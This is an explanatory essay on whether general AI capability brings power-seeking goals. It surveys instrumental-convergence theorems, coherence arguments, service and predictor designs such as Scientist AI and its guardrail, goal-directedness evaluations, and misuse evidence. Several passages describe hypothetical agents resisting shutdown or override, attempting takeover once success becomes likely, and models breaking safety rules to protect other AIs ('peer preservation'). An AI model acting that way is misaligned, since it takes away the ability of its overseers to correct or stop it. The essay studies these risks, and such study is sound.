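The philosopher Dmitri Gallow approaches the problem through decision theory instead of reward functions. He asks what to expect of an agent with randomly chosen basic desires. According to Clark, he finds that such desires bias the agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. The agent would be somewhat biased towards keeping its desires as they are and towards choices that leave it more options later. But Gallow doesn't find a bias towards self-preservation, and he concludes that we should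 give no better than even odds that the agent will act to promote its own survival.

This result is more modest than the three quarters in the assistant's case. Clark reports that Gallow questions how strong the biases are and how much they depend on how one picks the desires. Turner and colleagues get a clear majority because they rearrange rewards in an environment where shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave.

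Thorstad draws on Gallow to question the step from keeping options open to taking over. Disempowering people could close off options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. And a bias towards keeping options is not a bias towards making them as secure as possible. An assistant might prefer to stay switched on so that it can choose among three suppliers, without wanting to control them in case one closes.

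### Tarsney's core of truth

Tarsney accepts that the existing theorems assume too much and tries to prove something more general. He uses decision trees, which show the choices and chance events an agent may face before it reaches a final outcome. His agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its goals are random, meaning that every outcome is equally likely to be one it values highly, no set of values is ruled out in advance, and it almost certainly cares about something.

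He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent must choose between two positions, and one gives it more power.

- Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power.
- It is strict if the agent is more likely to choose it.
- It is absolute if the agent will choose it with probability 1.

An agent's power depends on the range of probabilities it can bring about. If a new position lets it do everything it could do before and something else, convergence is strict. If the new position extends its abilities in every direction, so that it can always make a better outcome a little more likely, convergence is absolute. An all-purpose resource such as money might come close to this. Survival is usually at least strictly convergent, because an agent that survives could do nothing and get whatever it would have got by dying.

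Gallow objects that if power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is a tautology that power is useful. Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary, but they imply that a position valuable enough to choose is also worth some risk. An agent that could extend its abilities in every direction would therefore accept at least a small chance of a bad outcome to do so.

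The larger problem is that real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney therefore also compares positions by the size and shape of their options, ignoring which outcomes they involve. This method resembles the rearrangements that Turner and colleagues use. It covers more choices, but he gets only weak convergence, or strict convergence under a more demanding condition.

He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict the choices of random agents. Take four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The expected utilities depend on how easy the agent is to please:

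| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is happy with almost anything prefers a position that protects it from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers one that offers the best chance of the one good outcome. Without knowing anything about how the agent got its goals, we cannot say which position it will prefer or which gives it more power.

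### When near-absolute power is available

This difficulty largely disappears if one option is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility. Real agents will never have this much power, but the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as attractive to such an agent. It would usually seek that ability unless it already expected to do very well without it or the attempt would require giving up too much.

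A made-up example shows how capability affects the choice. Suppose an agent values near-absolute power at 0.98, a failed attempt to get it at 0, and not trying at 0.6. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds about 61%, so the agent won't try with a 10% chance but will with a 70% chance. A system could therefore behave well for years, and a more capable version with the same goals could then try to take power.

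If the agent can already expect 0.95 without seeking power, however, it needs about a 97% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. Greater capability might also raise the required chance, because a more capable agent can often get more of what it wants by ordinary means. The example also leaves out any value the agent places on people staying in control, which could make even successful power-seeking unattractive. Greater capability makes a takeover more attractive only if it improves the chance of success more than it improves the alternatives.

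Turner and colleagues give an example in which greater skill changes which direction offers more power. An agent can go left, where two end states are easy to reach, or right, where there are three. Two of those three are almost impossible to find, because only one action out of an astronomically large number leads to each. An agent that has learned by trial and error will have missed them, so it will have more power on the left, while an agent that knows the whole environment will have more on the right.

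The agent's power at the starting point also grows as it learns. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, power is 1/2 when the agent acts at random. It rises to 3/4 when the agent can choose among the three easy end states, and to 5/6 when it can choose among all five. The environment stays the same, so the entire increase comes from what the agent has learned.

Tarsney thinks convergence will be much less informative if future AI agents live in a world like today's, where trying to gain power is risky and even the most powerful individuals cannot hope to come close to absolute power. It also matters whether one agent's gain in power is another's loss. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost anything. Power becomes at least partly competitive when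 agents want different things and refuse to defer.

### Whether the theorems apply to harmless goals

The theorems don't require an agent to be hostile, or even to value its own survival. But they don't support the claim that capability is dangerous without misaligned goals, because they are about most goals, and most goals in their sense are misaligned. Suppose the organiser would most like the assistant to shut down, then to use the wholesaler, then the shops, and lastly the tanker. Only one of the 24 arrangements matches her preferences, and an assistant with that arrangement shuts down. Most of the other 23 favour carrying on, but assistants with those arrangements don't want what she wants.

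An aligned agent can also have good reasons to keep itself running. Turner and Tadepalli mention a robot mapmaker whose users would want it to prevent its own deactivation. The robot would be doing its job by seeking power in the technical sense. The theorems do not distinguish this robot from one that holds on to power against its users' wishes.

The theorems are more relevant to misspecified objectives. Suppose the developers rewarded the assistant for delivering water but forgot to reward it for obeying an instruction to stop. The best policy would be to keep delivering water after being told to stop, even though the assistant had no standing goal of its own. This is clear from the rewards alone, but the theorems give a reason to expect similar trouble from many different mistakes.

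Clark comes closer to an argument about agents with good goals. An agent with the correct goal of promoting human welfare would defeat that goal by killing people. But without harming anyone, it could make people less likely to override it, perhaps by influencing them or becoming indispensable. Clark argues that the possibility of an override lowers the expected success of almost any goal, so the agent has some reason to make an override less likely. This argument does not depend on which goals are most common, so the objections to counting do not affect it.

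But the argument applies only if the agent treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect human oversight to correct its mistakes. Under suitable conditions, an agent that is unsure what its goal should be would prefer to defer to people, because it might learn from being overridden. Clark also concedes that showing the direction of an effect but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Like the theorems, the argument assumes an agent that already has something to maximise, so it cannot show that general capability would produce such an agent.

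## Whether general capability can exist without goals

The power-seeking theorems assume that an AI has goals. That assumption would hardly matter if general capability always brought goals with it. In that case, there might also be no real system that has general capability without misaligned goals, because the goals it came with could easily be the wrong ones. If capability can exist without goals, developers could in principle build a strong AI that has no goals of its own.

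When the charity organiser asks her assistant for 5,000 bottles of water, it accepts an objective for that one task. If she cancels the run, the objective ends and the assistant should stop looking for water. A standing goal would continue after the cancellation. The version of the assistant that opened credit lines with four wholesalers would keep trying to increase its funds, whatever she asked for next. One way to tell a task objective from a standing goal is therefore to change or withdraw the request and see what the assistant keeps doing.

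A standing goal need not be bad. Developers try to make their models helpful and honest in every conversation, without users having to ask. The distinction between a standing goal and an assigned task is also less clear when the task is very long. If the organiser asks the assistant to keep all the charity's events supplied for ten years, it has only the objective she gave it, but for those ten years it has much the same reasons to stay switched on and hold on to money as an agent with a standing goal.

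### Whether reasoning needs an objective

Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that general intelligence is inseparable from goal-directedness. He compares general reasoning to a function in a computer program that needs an objective as one of its inputs and has nothing to compute without one. For example, the assistant cannot work out how to respond to the wholesaler's bankruptcy without knowing what the organiser wants. If she wants water, it should ring another wholesaler, but if she wants to recover money the bankrupt one owes her, it should ring the liquidators.

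Ruthenis says that this does not give a general intelligence a fixed goal. He thinks its generality includes being able to aim at any objective. So the argument shows that a reasoner has some objective at every step, but not that it keeps the same one between tasks. The objective might even be to answer a question as accurately as possible.

Ruthenis is still pessimistic about avoiding the problem by building an AI that isn't an agent. He thinks developers can't remove an AI's ability to deceive and plot while keeping its ability to design advanced technology, any more than they could build one that drives red cars but not blue ones. This claim is only about abilities, and an AI that can deceive and plot may never want to. Ruthenis concludes that the only hope is to make the AI want not to be malign. That would be a standing goal, so on his view a safe general AI needs at least one.

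In a 2025 paper summarised in *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, Dolgikh makes the stronger claim that as AI approaches general intelligence, it becomes able to explore, adapt and develop goals by itself, which may lead it to diverge from human norms. Dolgikh considers this divergence a logical consequence of open-ended intelligence rather than a design flaw.

Much of Dolgikh's argument follows from counting the development of goals as part of general intelligence. A system that forms its own goals will have some that nobody gave it. But if general capability is only the ability to find what works, a system needs to invent means, such as ringing a tanker company, and not new ends. The argument is a good reason to expect trouble if developers deliberately build an AI that chooses its own goals. It doesn't show that every general system would choose them, or that every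 divergence from human norms would be harmful.

### Whether intelligence would improve an AI's goals

Müller and Cannon, to whom Häggström is replying, expect intelligence to improve an AI's goals. They summarise the standard argument for existential risk in two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

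They argue that the first premise is about general intelligence, which covers every relevant human ability, including ethical reasoning. An AI that far surpassed people at ethics would surely see that it is wrong to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips, and would change its goal. So the second premise looks false if it is also about general intelligence. It is plausible if it is about instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at serving whatever goal one has. But that skill alone doesn't amount to surpassing people in virtually every domain, which the first premise requires.

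Häggström replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, because he can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. He accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would. But while it reflects, its only standard for comparing goals is the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its own.

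He describes one exception. A more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers to maintain a heap the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, containing 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser accepts and rewrites its goal, but does so for the sake of paperclips.

Müller and Cannon also complain that their opponents are arbitrary about which thoughts an AI can have. Their opponents assume that an AI that plays Go can realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström answers that the AI can consider both thoughts but will accept only the first. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "better" means winning more games, so the claim about promises is false. Greater intelligence should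 make the agent less likely to believe that claim, just as it should make it less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

This answer depends on what "better" means. If moral realism is correct, some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's goals, and Häggström concedes that this leaves some questions unsettled. But Müller and Cannon are right only if the AI also cares about those truths. It could know that killing people breaks one of the Ten Commandments and still see no reason to obey them.

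Häggström explains well why an AI with a fixed final goal would rarely reason its way out of it. But his argument assumes the AI already has such a goal, so it can't show that general intelligence produces one. He doubts that even people have final goals, and thinks our uncertainty about what we want is part of why other people can influence us so easily. An AI that learned from human writing and gets a new objective with every request may be more like us than like the paperclip maximiser. Reflection could then change its behaviour a lot, for better or worse.

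### Coherence arguments

Coherence arguments are meant to show that goals grow stronger by themselves. They start from the observation that inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off. Suppose the assistant prefers the wholesaler to the shops, the shops to the tanker company, and the tanker company to the wholesaler, and will pay £10 to switch to an option it prefers. If it starts with the wholesaler, it will pay to switch to the tanker company, then to the shops, then back to the wholesaler. It will have spent £30 to return to the option it started with.

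Under standard assumptions, an agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. So a system that noticed its inconsistencies might modify itself to become more like a utility maximiser. In a list of counterarguments written for AI Impacts, Katja Grace agrees that this would matter, because many utility functions give an agent reason to control anything that could help it. For example, a person who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube could settle for red cubes, but if energy is scarce, each has a reason to keep it from the other.

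Grace doubts that the pressure towards coherence is strong or reliable enough to produce such an agent. She imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. Its preferences are still circular. She suspects such failures are rarer than improvements, but says she doesn't know. How fast a real system would become coherent, and how coherent it would have to be to cause a disaster, are empirical questions.

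No physical system can fully maximise a utility function, because the computation is intractable. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems, including people, that push towards some outcome without being maximisers. She imagines a range from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Buyers have reasons to want something in between. An AI that works out its own strategy saves them effort, but one that pursues its objective too hard may cause damage they don't want. Grace compares these buyers to employers, who often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

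One of Grace's pseudo-agents consists only of if-then rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent. But Grace says we shouldn't expect it to find new routes to its objective or to cope reliably with new circumstances, so it doesn't show that a general system can lack goals, only that a *useful* one can. Her imagined AIs that try to make Walmart profitable are a better example. They forecast the market and make strategic plans, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because nobody designed them to behave that way.

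Even if the pressure is strong, we can infer little about standing goals from coherence arguments. They apply to systems that already have preferences, so they can't explain where the first preferences come from. They also leave open what the preferences are about and how long they last. An assistant could have consistent preferences about how to get the water today and completely different ones tomorrow.

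### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes general intelligence as a property of a collection of AI services rather than of a single mind. Each service does one kind of task, such as translating a text or designing a part, and one of them develops new services. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. The collection could supply agents, but it doesn't need them to improve.

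In the organiser's case, one service might find suppliers, another compare prices and a third plan the lorries' route. When the wholesaler goes bankrupt, there is no service for hiring water tankers, so a development service builds one and the organiser decides whether to use it. Together the services have handled a situation nobody prepared them for, which is general capability, although none of them pursues anything beyond its own task.

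Drexler argues that a service can know a great deal about the world and still have a narrow job. A translation system does better if it understands medicine, law and football, but this doesn't give it any interest in them. He also turns the orthogonality thesis against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it can also go with limited goals that give a system no reason to gather resources. (As with the paint shop's pink cars, this shows only that such systems are possible.)

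Drexler's discussion of advice shows how the same ability can come with or without an incentive to manipulate. If developers reward the assistant whenever the water arrives, it has an incentive to frighten the organiser into choosing the most reliable supplier. If they instead reward it for accurately predicting what would happen under each of her options, it has no incentive to steer her towards any of them. Drexler warns that competition may still favour AI systems that produce appealing messages.

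He does not claim that services are safe. They could help bad actors, make addictive products easier to build, and help people build dangerous agents. He also thinks researchers need to do more work on how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services.

Drexler was more confident that there would be little demand for general agents. He thought they offered no compelling value over services, and that competition gave people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the leading AI companies were focusing on agents that could pursue goals across almost all human tasks. This suggests that market forces alone won't produce Drexler's alternative, though it doesn't show that the alternative is impossible.

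### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and his co-authors propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and predict what will happen but would not act to bring anything about. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025 to build it, says agency depends on the actions open to a system, its goal-directedness and its intelligence. LawZero wants to limit the first two and increase the third.

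The proposal assumes that unwanted goals come from how developers train AI, not from intelligence itself. A model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. Further training then rewards it for answers people like, which favours influencing people over informing them. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. Protecting other AIs has no obvious use in completing a user's task, so it looks more like loyalty copied from humans than a means to an end.

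Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail. It has three stages:

1. Software converts the training data into statements and separates facts from claims. If a blogger writes that AI systems deserve to survive, the data records that a blogger wrote this on a certain date. The predictor then has to explain why someone would write it, instead of learning to write it too.
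2. Training adjusts the predictor to give the probabilities that best fit this fixed body of data. It never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. The paper calls this property consequence invariance.
3. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides which questions to ask and whether to release each answer. It also uses the predictor as a guardrail, asking how likely an answer or action is to cause a specific harm.

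The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. If $p_1$ is the predicted probability of harm after release, $p_0$ is the probability after withholding, and $\alpha$ is a threshold that people set, the system withholds the answer when

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha.$$

If an answer would raise the probability of a disaster from 0.1% to 1%, the left-hand side is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block the answer and a threshold of 3 would allow it. A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 gives almost the same figure, so the rule depends on the ratio between the two probabilities rather than the difference.

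A predictor can also affect the world by being believed, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. In their earlier paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. This would remove the incentive to choose a forecast that makes itself come true.

The 2026 paper contains a mathematical argument that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The argument assumes that such patterns are rare among the predictors that training could start from, and that training does not favour them.

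A hypothetical example shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose a harmful plan gets past the guardrail only if the predictor underestimates the risk on ten separate questions, and it has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so on each. The chance of all ten errors is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> if they are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 if a single flaw would cause them all. Consequence invariance removes one obvious source of shared flaws, a reward for getting plans approved, but it does not fix gaps in the data. Even without such a reward, a predictor that had never learned about some hazard could underestimate the risk on all ten questions.

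Bengio and colleagues' safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes of this kind or deliberate misuse. They also don't have a finished method for the first stage, so they describe only what converting the data must achieve. That is a large gap, because separating facts from claims is supposed to keep human drives out of the predictor.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises the separate objection that training for true answers need not produce honesty. An agent is honest if it reports what it believes is most probable. But an agent that reports whatever its trainers would mark as correct gets the same reward as an honest one wherever the trainers are right. The two agents answer differently only in situations unlike those in training, where the trainers might be wrong. The objection is about agents, and Bengio and his co-authors argue that their training wouldn't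 produce an agent. If they are wrong, the objection applies to their predictor too.

Nobody has yet demonstrated a full Scientist AI, so the case that a highly general system can exist without goals still rests on a design and a conditional proof. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026. The Canadian and German governments have committed C$300 million to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

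### Wrapping a predictor in an agent

Even if LawZero succeeds, someone could turn the predictor into an agent with a short program. The program lists possible actions and queries the predictor for the probability that the water will arrive by morning if the assistant takes each one. It carries out the action with the highest probability, adds the result to the next round of queries and repeats. The predictor then does the modelling and scoring for an agent, although it has no goals and only answers questions. The program in Veedrac's paperclip story did much the same with a language model.

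Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not prevent this. Their own design uses a similar program whenever the system has to act. In an example from *AI Safety*, a program proposes installing a software patch and uses the predictor to forecast the consequences. Their version has a guardrail and code that people can audit, but a user who has the predictor can leave the guardrail out, and a company whose rivals have faster agents will be tempted to do so.

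A wrapped predictor's objective is written in the program, where people can read, change or delete it, whereas a standing goal that an AI acquired in training is hard to find among billions of weights. If the wrapped system does harm, the cause will be the objective that someone wrote or the way the program pursues it. This makes it close to the system in the original claim, which is dangerous and has great general capability but no misaligned goals of its own.

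Capability without goals therefore seems possible for a component of an AI system. The system people build around it is much less likely to lack goals, because an objective is easy to add and makes the system more useful.

### Generality as one ingredient

Some accounts of AI risk treat generality as only one of several things a dangerous system needs. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), gives three conditions:

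- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that its model represents, reasonably accurately, what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

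None of these three conditions explicitly requires great breadth. An AI that was superhuman only at persuasion and business strategy might meet them all, even if it couldn't fold a shirt or prove a theorem. Meeting them isn't enough for disaster, because Carlsmith's argument has further premises. One is that such systems will be much harder to build if they don't seek power in unintended ways than if they do but still look attractive to deploy.

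In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre reinterprets AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the danger is greatest when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. On this view, developers could avoid much of the danger by leaving out one of the three. For instance, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins can be extremely intelligent at its task without being general.

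Scientist AI would score very highly on Aguirre's generality and intelligence but lack autonomy. It could also meet two of Carlsmith's conditions, since a good model of the world includes knowledge of what power is for, but it would not make and carry out plans. The short program around it would supply both the autonomy and the planning. So these accounts are most reassuring if the missing property is hard to add. Wrapping a protein predictor in a program could not easily turn it into a master strategist, but wrapping a general predictor in one makes it an agent.

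### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have also tried to measure how far current models pursue a goal, separately from how capable they are. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Under this definition, a model falls short of full goal-directedness only if it performs worse than its capabilities allow, so a model that fails for lack of ability can still be fully goal-directed.

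Their score places a model's actual result between the result of acting at random and the best result its abilities allow:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model's tower is 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that was worse at measuring, and could reach 16 cm at most, would score 1 for the same tower.

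The difficulty is finding out what a model could have done. Everitt and his co-authors split each task into parts and tested the model on every part separately. They then simulated how well it would have done on the whole task if it had performed each part as well as it did alone. There were four main tasks, all in a simulated world of three to five blocks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
| --- | --- |
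| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower |
| Cognitive effort | Work out from known heights how to make two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Work this out and build the towers, despite random disturbances |
| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first |

Each measurement was slightly inaccurate, so a careful model would take several. In the building tasks, there was a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear.

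The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in spring 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, even on these simple tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built poor towers.

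The models' ranking on goal-directedness stayed roughly the same from task to task, and it mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. Goal-directedness also differed from ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower they had been told to build, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

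This is some evidence that capability and the drive to use it can vary separately. However, it comes from models that are now old, and the researchers excluded "thinking" models because they kept inventing the environment's replies. Today's agents work on tasks for days and might score very differently. Everitt and his co-authors also point out that an AI must be excessively goal-directed to use unsafe means, and that many ethical principles ask people to pursue their goals only partly, for example by making money but not through fraud. But a model that skips its measurements is only careless, and a low score doesn't show whether a model was careless or held back on principle.

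The tests covered only the goal in the prompt, so they could not detect standing goals, which could distort the results. For example, a model that learned in training to finish quickly might stop measuring for that reason. Its score would then reflect a conflict between two goals rather than a lack of drive.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to testing for goals nobody asked for. It tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, could move through simple mazes to a marked square. The model became less accurate in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square every time.

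Then they removed the door and left the key, which now served no purpose. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the route with a useless key about two thirds of the time. The stated objective doesn't explain this preference for keys, but the preference is weak evidence of a standing goal, since the model may have learned that keys in mazes are usually worth having.

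Arghal and colleagues don't think behaviour alone can settle such questions. A model may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and one with a misaligned goal may behave well because that serves the goal. So they also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including where the model and its target were, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions broadly fitted this map, so some of its mistakes may have come from misjudging where things were rather than from wanting something else. But the researchers knew which goal to look for because they had put it in the prompt, which wouldn't be true of a search for an unknown standing goal.

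## Harm when people supply the goal

A system with no goals of its own still works towards the objectives people give it. It can cause harm if the objective is malicious, like the reseller's, or badly specified, like the reward for confirmed orders that left the runners without water.

### Who gains from a more capable tool

Capability can make misuse worse by giving more people a dangerous ability, or by improving the ability of people who already have it. A cheap gadget that opened ordinary locks could let thousands more people commit burglary, while a better drill would help a few professionals open a bank vault. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) expects language models mainly to widen access to dangerous biology, and specialised design tools mainly to increase the maximum harm anyone could do.

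The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory found little effect (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

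These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

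The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often got the details wrong when a task required exact analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. People who used the models more did no better than those who used them less. The trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and the models it tested are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

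Evidence suggests, however, that AI can help skilled users cause harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 states that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In one of the company's tests, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without a specialist outperformed all three pairs with one. Independent experts estimated that producing such plans without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days.

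Anthropic thinks access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six pairs are weak evidence for that. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the generalists would take the top two places only one time in five. The ranking makes a large specialist advantage less likely, but a modest one could easily remain. All six pairs had AI, so the graders could only guess how much time it saved.

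In its chemistry tests, Anthropic found that people with more expertise benefited more from the model. One reason may be that the model presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had looked them up or invented them. An expert can recalculate a figure that looks wrong, but a beginner may not know which figures to doubt. This would help explain why Hong's beginners gained so little, although the results are hard to compare because the models were about a year apart and Anthropic's participants wrote plans, while Hong's had to get experiments to work in a lab.

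Anthropic is also judging its own product. It has reasons to understate the danger and, because danger is a sign of capability, some reason to overstate it.

Attempts at misuse are easier to find than proof of harm. In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The people in its case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether they meant harm. It was more definite about computer security, writing that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* adds that only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the company's newest class of models. The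 report therefore shows more about what people try to do than about what the strongest models would let them achieve.

### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI directly with skilled people in experiments covering nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again.

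The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international tournament. They chose the policies and were paid to research them. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two studies was above the AI's average.

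In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Its checkable claims also fell from 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each kind of persuader was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

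This complicates the link between misuse and general capability. An AI needs broad knowledge to come up with 37 relevant claims on any of ten policies, but the debaters had plenty of knowledge too. They lacked speed, which is different from the ability to handle unfamiliar situations. A system could become more useful to a propagandist just by becoming faster and cheaper.

The effects also faded. Among the people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants had volunteered for a paid study. A political campaign would find it much harder to hold people's attention for that long, and would probably have to do so repeatedly.

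Rival campaigns could use the same tool, so their efforts might partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer ones. But they also point out that, even with equal access, companies would still have a lot of influence because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

### Whether misuse needs a general system

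A system can find dangerous things without being general. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a program that designs molecules for use as medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. When its objective was changed to seek toxic molecules, it proposed 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them. The program could only design molecules, and it sought toxic ones only because people had set that objective.

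Specialised biological design tools raise the same problem. They can be extremely good at predicting or proposing proteins and genetic sequences without understanding conversation, money or people. This ability is useful for medicine, but it might one day help someone design something more harmful than anything found in nature.

Turning a design into a weapon, however, requires testing it, making it and delivering it, and each step takes different skills. When Anthropic's testers used Mythos 5 to plan chemical attacks, some plans looked plausible but depended on untested physics and on scaling up production in ways the model could not work out. A narrow design tool would give even less help with those steps.

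Generality might matter most when people supply the goal. A general model can explain what a specialised tool's output means, run the tool for someone who doesn't know how, and suggest what to do when an experiment fails. A beginner would get more help from using both than from using either alone. The boundary between general and specialised models is also becoming less clear, as Anthropic now tests its general models against specialised protein models.

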